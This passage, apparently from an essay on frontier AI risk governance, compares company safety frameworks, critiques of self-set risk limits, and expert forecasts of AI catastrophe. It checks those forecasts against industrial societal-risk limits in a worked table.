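Companies have a reason to underestimate their risks. Collman and colleagues think that an honest account of the total risk would discourage investors and lead policymakers to question whether the leading AI companies should be allowed to exist. In five frameworks published between 2023 and early 2025, all since revised, they found no stated level of acceptable residual risk and no process for estimating probabilities. They still want companies to publish numbers, even if the numbers are guesses, largely so that critics can challenge them.

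Collman and colleagues also want the numbers to include dangers that nobody has identified. Anthropic's framework at the time left out highly persuasive AI because the company didn't understand the capability well enough. They reply that the company could justify leaving it out with a supported claim that the risk is below some percentage, but not with a lack of understanding. However, a company can't derive a probability for unknown dangers from a risk model, so this part of the total would be almost pure judgement and the easiest part to understate.

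Khlaaf and West worry instead that the language of safety engineering can make weak standards look respectable, which they call "safety revisionism". In established industries, a safety case is an argument that a system meets an existing target. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to help set the target. Drawing on Starr, they argue that in a democracy technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which to accept.

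Their paper includes the four grades that engineers use for safety equipment, which can be used to roughly check AI safeguards. Equipment in the lowest grade may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and equipment in the highest at most 0.01%. xAI's former limit, which let a model answer up to 1 in 20 restricted questions, would fall in the lowest grade. The safeguards in the earlier invented example, which failed to stop 15% of AI-assisted attacks, would not qualify for any grade.

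This objection is more to companies choosing their own limits than to borrowing limits, since Khlaaf and West want AI in military and critical systems to meet established limits. They offer less guidance on misuse and loss of control, which they regard as largely speculative and outside traditional safety engineering. They disagree sharply with Collman and colleagues about those dangers, but both groups would get much of what they want if companies published their estimates and somebody else set the limit.

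A regulator could discourage low estimates by requiring companies to forecast minor incidents too. If a company predicts one minor incident every two years and the prediction is right, the chance of at least four in a single year is about 1 in 570. If four did happen, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the company's estimates for larger events, which it can't check in this way.

### Current forecasts compared with the limits

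MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the views of 272 experts on 24 areas of AI risk. In 18 of them, the average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies took no further measures. "Catastrophe" meant, for example, more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. With cost-effective measures, the average estimate was still above 10% in five areas and above 5% in all 24.

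The definition covers very unequal harms. US agencies value a life at $10 million, so $100 billion equals 10,000 deaths, a hundredth of the 1 million deaths in the first part of the definition. The figures are also averages, which a minority of high estimates can pull up. If four-fifths of a panel said 1% and the rest said 50%, the average would be nearly 11%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a lower bar for deaths. In May and June 2026, it asked a panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. The experts also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031. Combined with their 62%, this implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. That is hard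 to reconcile with the MIT study, where each of 18 areas had at least a 10% chance of something usually much worse by 2030. Much of the MIT figure may come from gradual or intangible harms that would not count as an event.

The panel separately considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

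The table compares these forecasts with HSE's 2008 limit for several industrial sites, extended with a slope of −1. On that line, the permitted yearly frequency is 0.1 divided by the number of deaths. The table spreads each forecast evenly over its period.

| Forecast | Chance per year | Deaths used for the limit | Limit per year | Forecast is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major event by 2050, 62% | 3.9% | 50 | 0.2% | 19 times |
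| One MIT risk area, 10%, as $100 billion in damage | 2.1% | 10,000 (equivalent) | 10⁻⁵ | 2,100 times |
| One MIT risk area, 10%, as deaths | 2.1% | 1 million | 10⁻⁷ | 210,000 times |
| 10% of humanity by 2050, slow progress, 1% | 0.04% | 820 million | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.4 million times |
| 10% of humanity by 2050, rapid progress, 5% | 0.2% | 820 million | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 17 million times |

The comparison in the first row depends on scope. HSE wrote its limit for a group of sites in one country, while the forecast covers every use of AI worldwide, including military systems. The world has about 120 times as many people as the UK. If the limit were loosened by that factor, it would allow such an event about once every four years, and the forecast would be well within it. With the same adjustment, the figure in the last row would still be more than 100,000 times too high.

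Limits based on costs and benefits lead to a different conclusion. A 5% chance that at least a tenth of humanity dies gives the average person a 0.5% to 5% risk of death. That range is mostly below the 4.9% risk that Jones's planner would accept in return for 10% growth.

The forecasts also depend on what governments do. Some panel members thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
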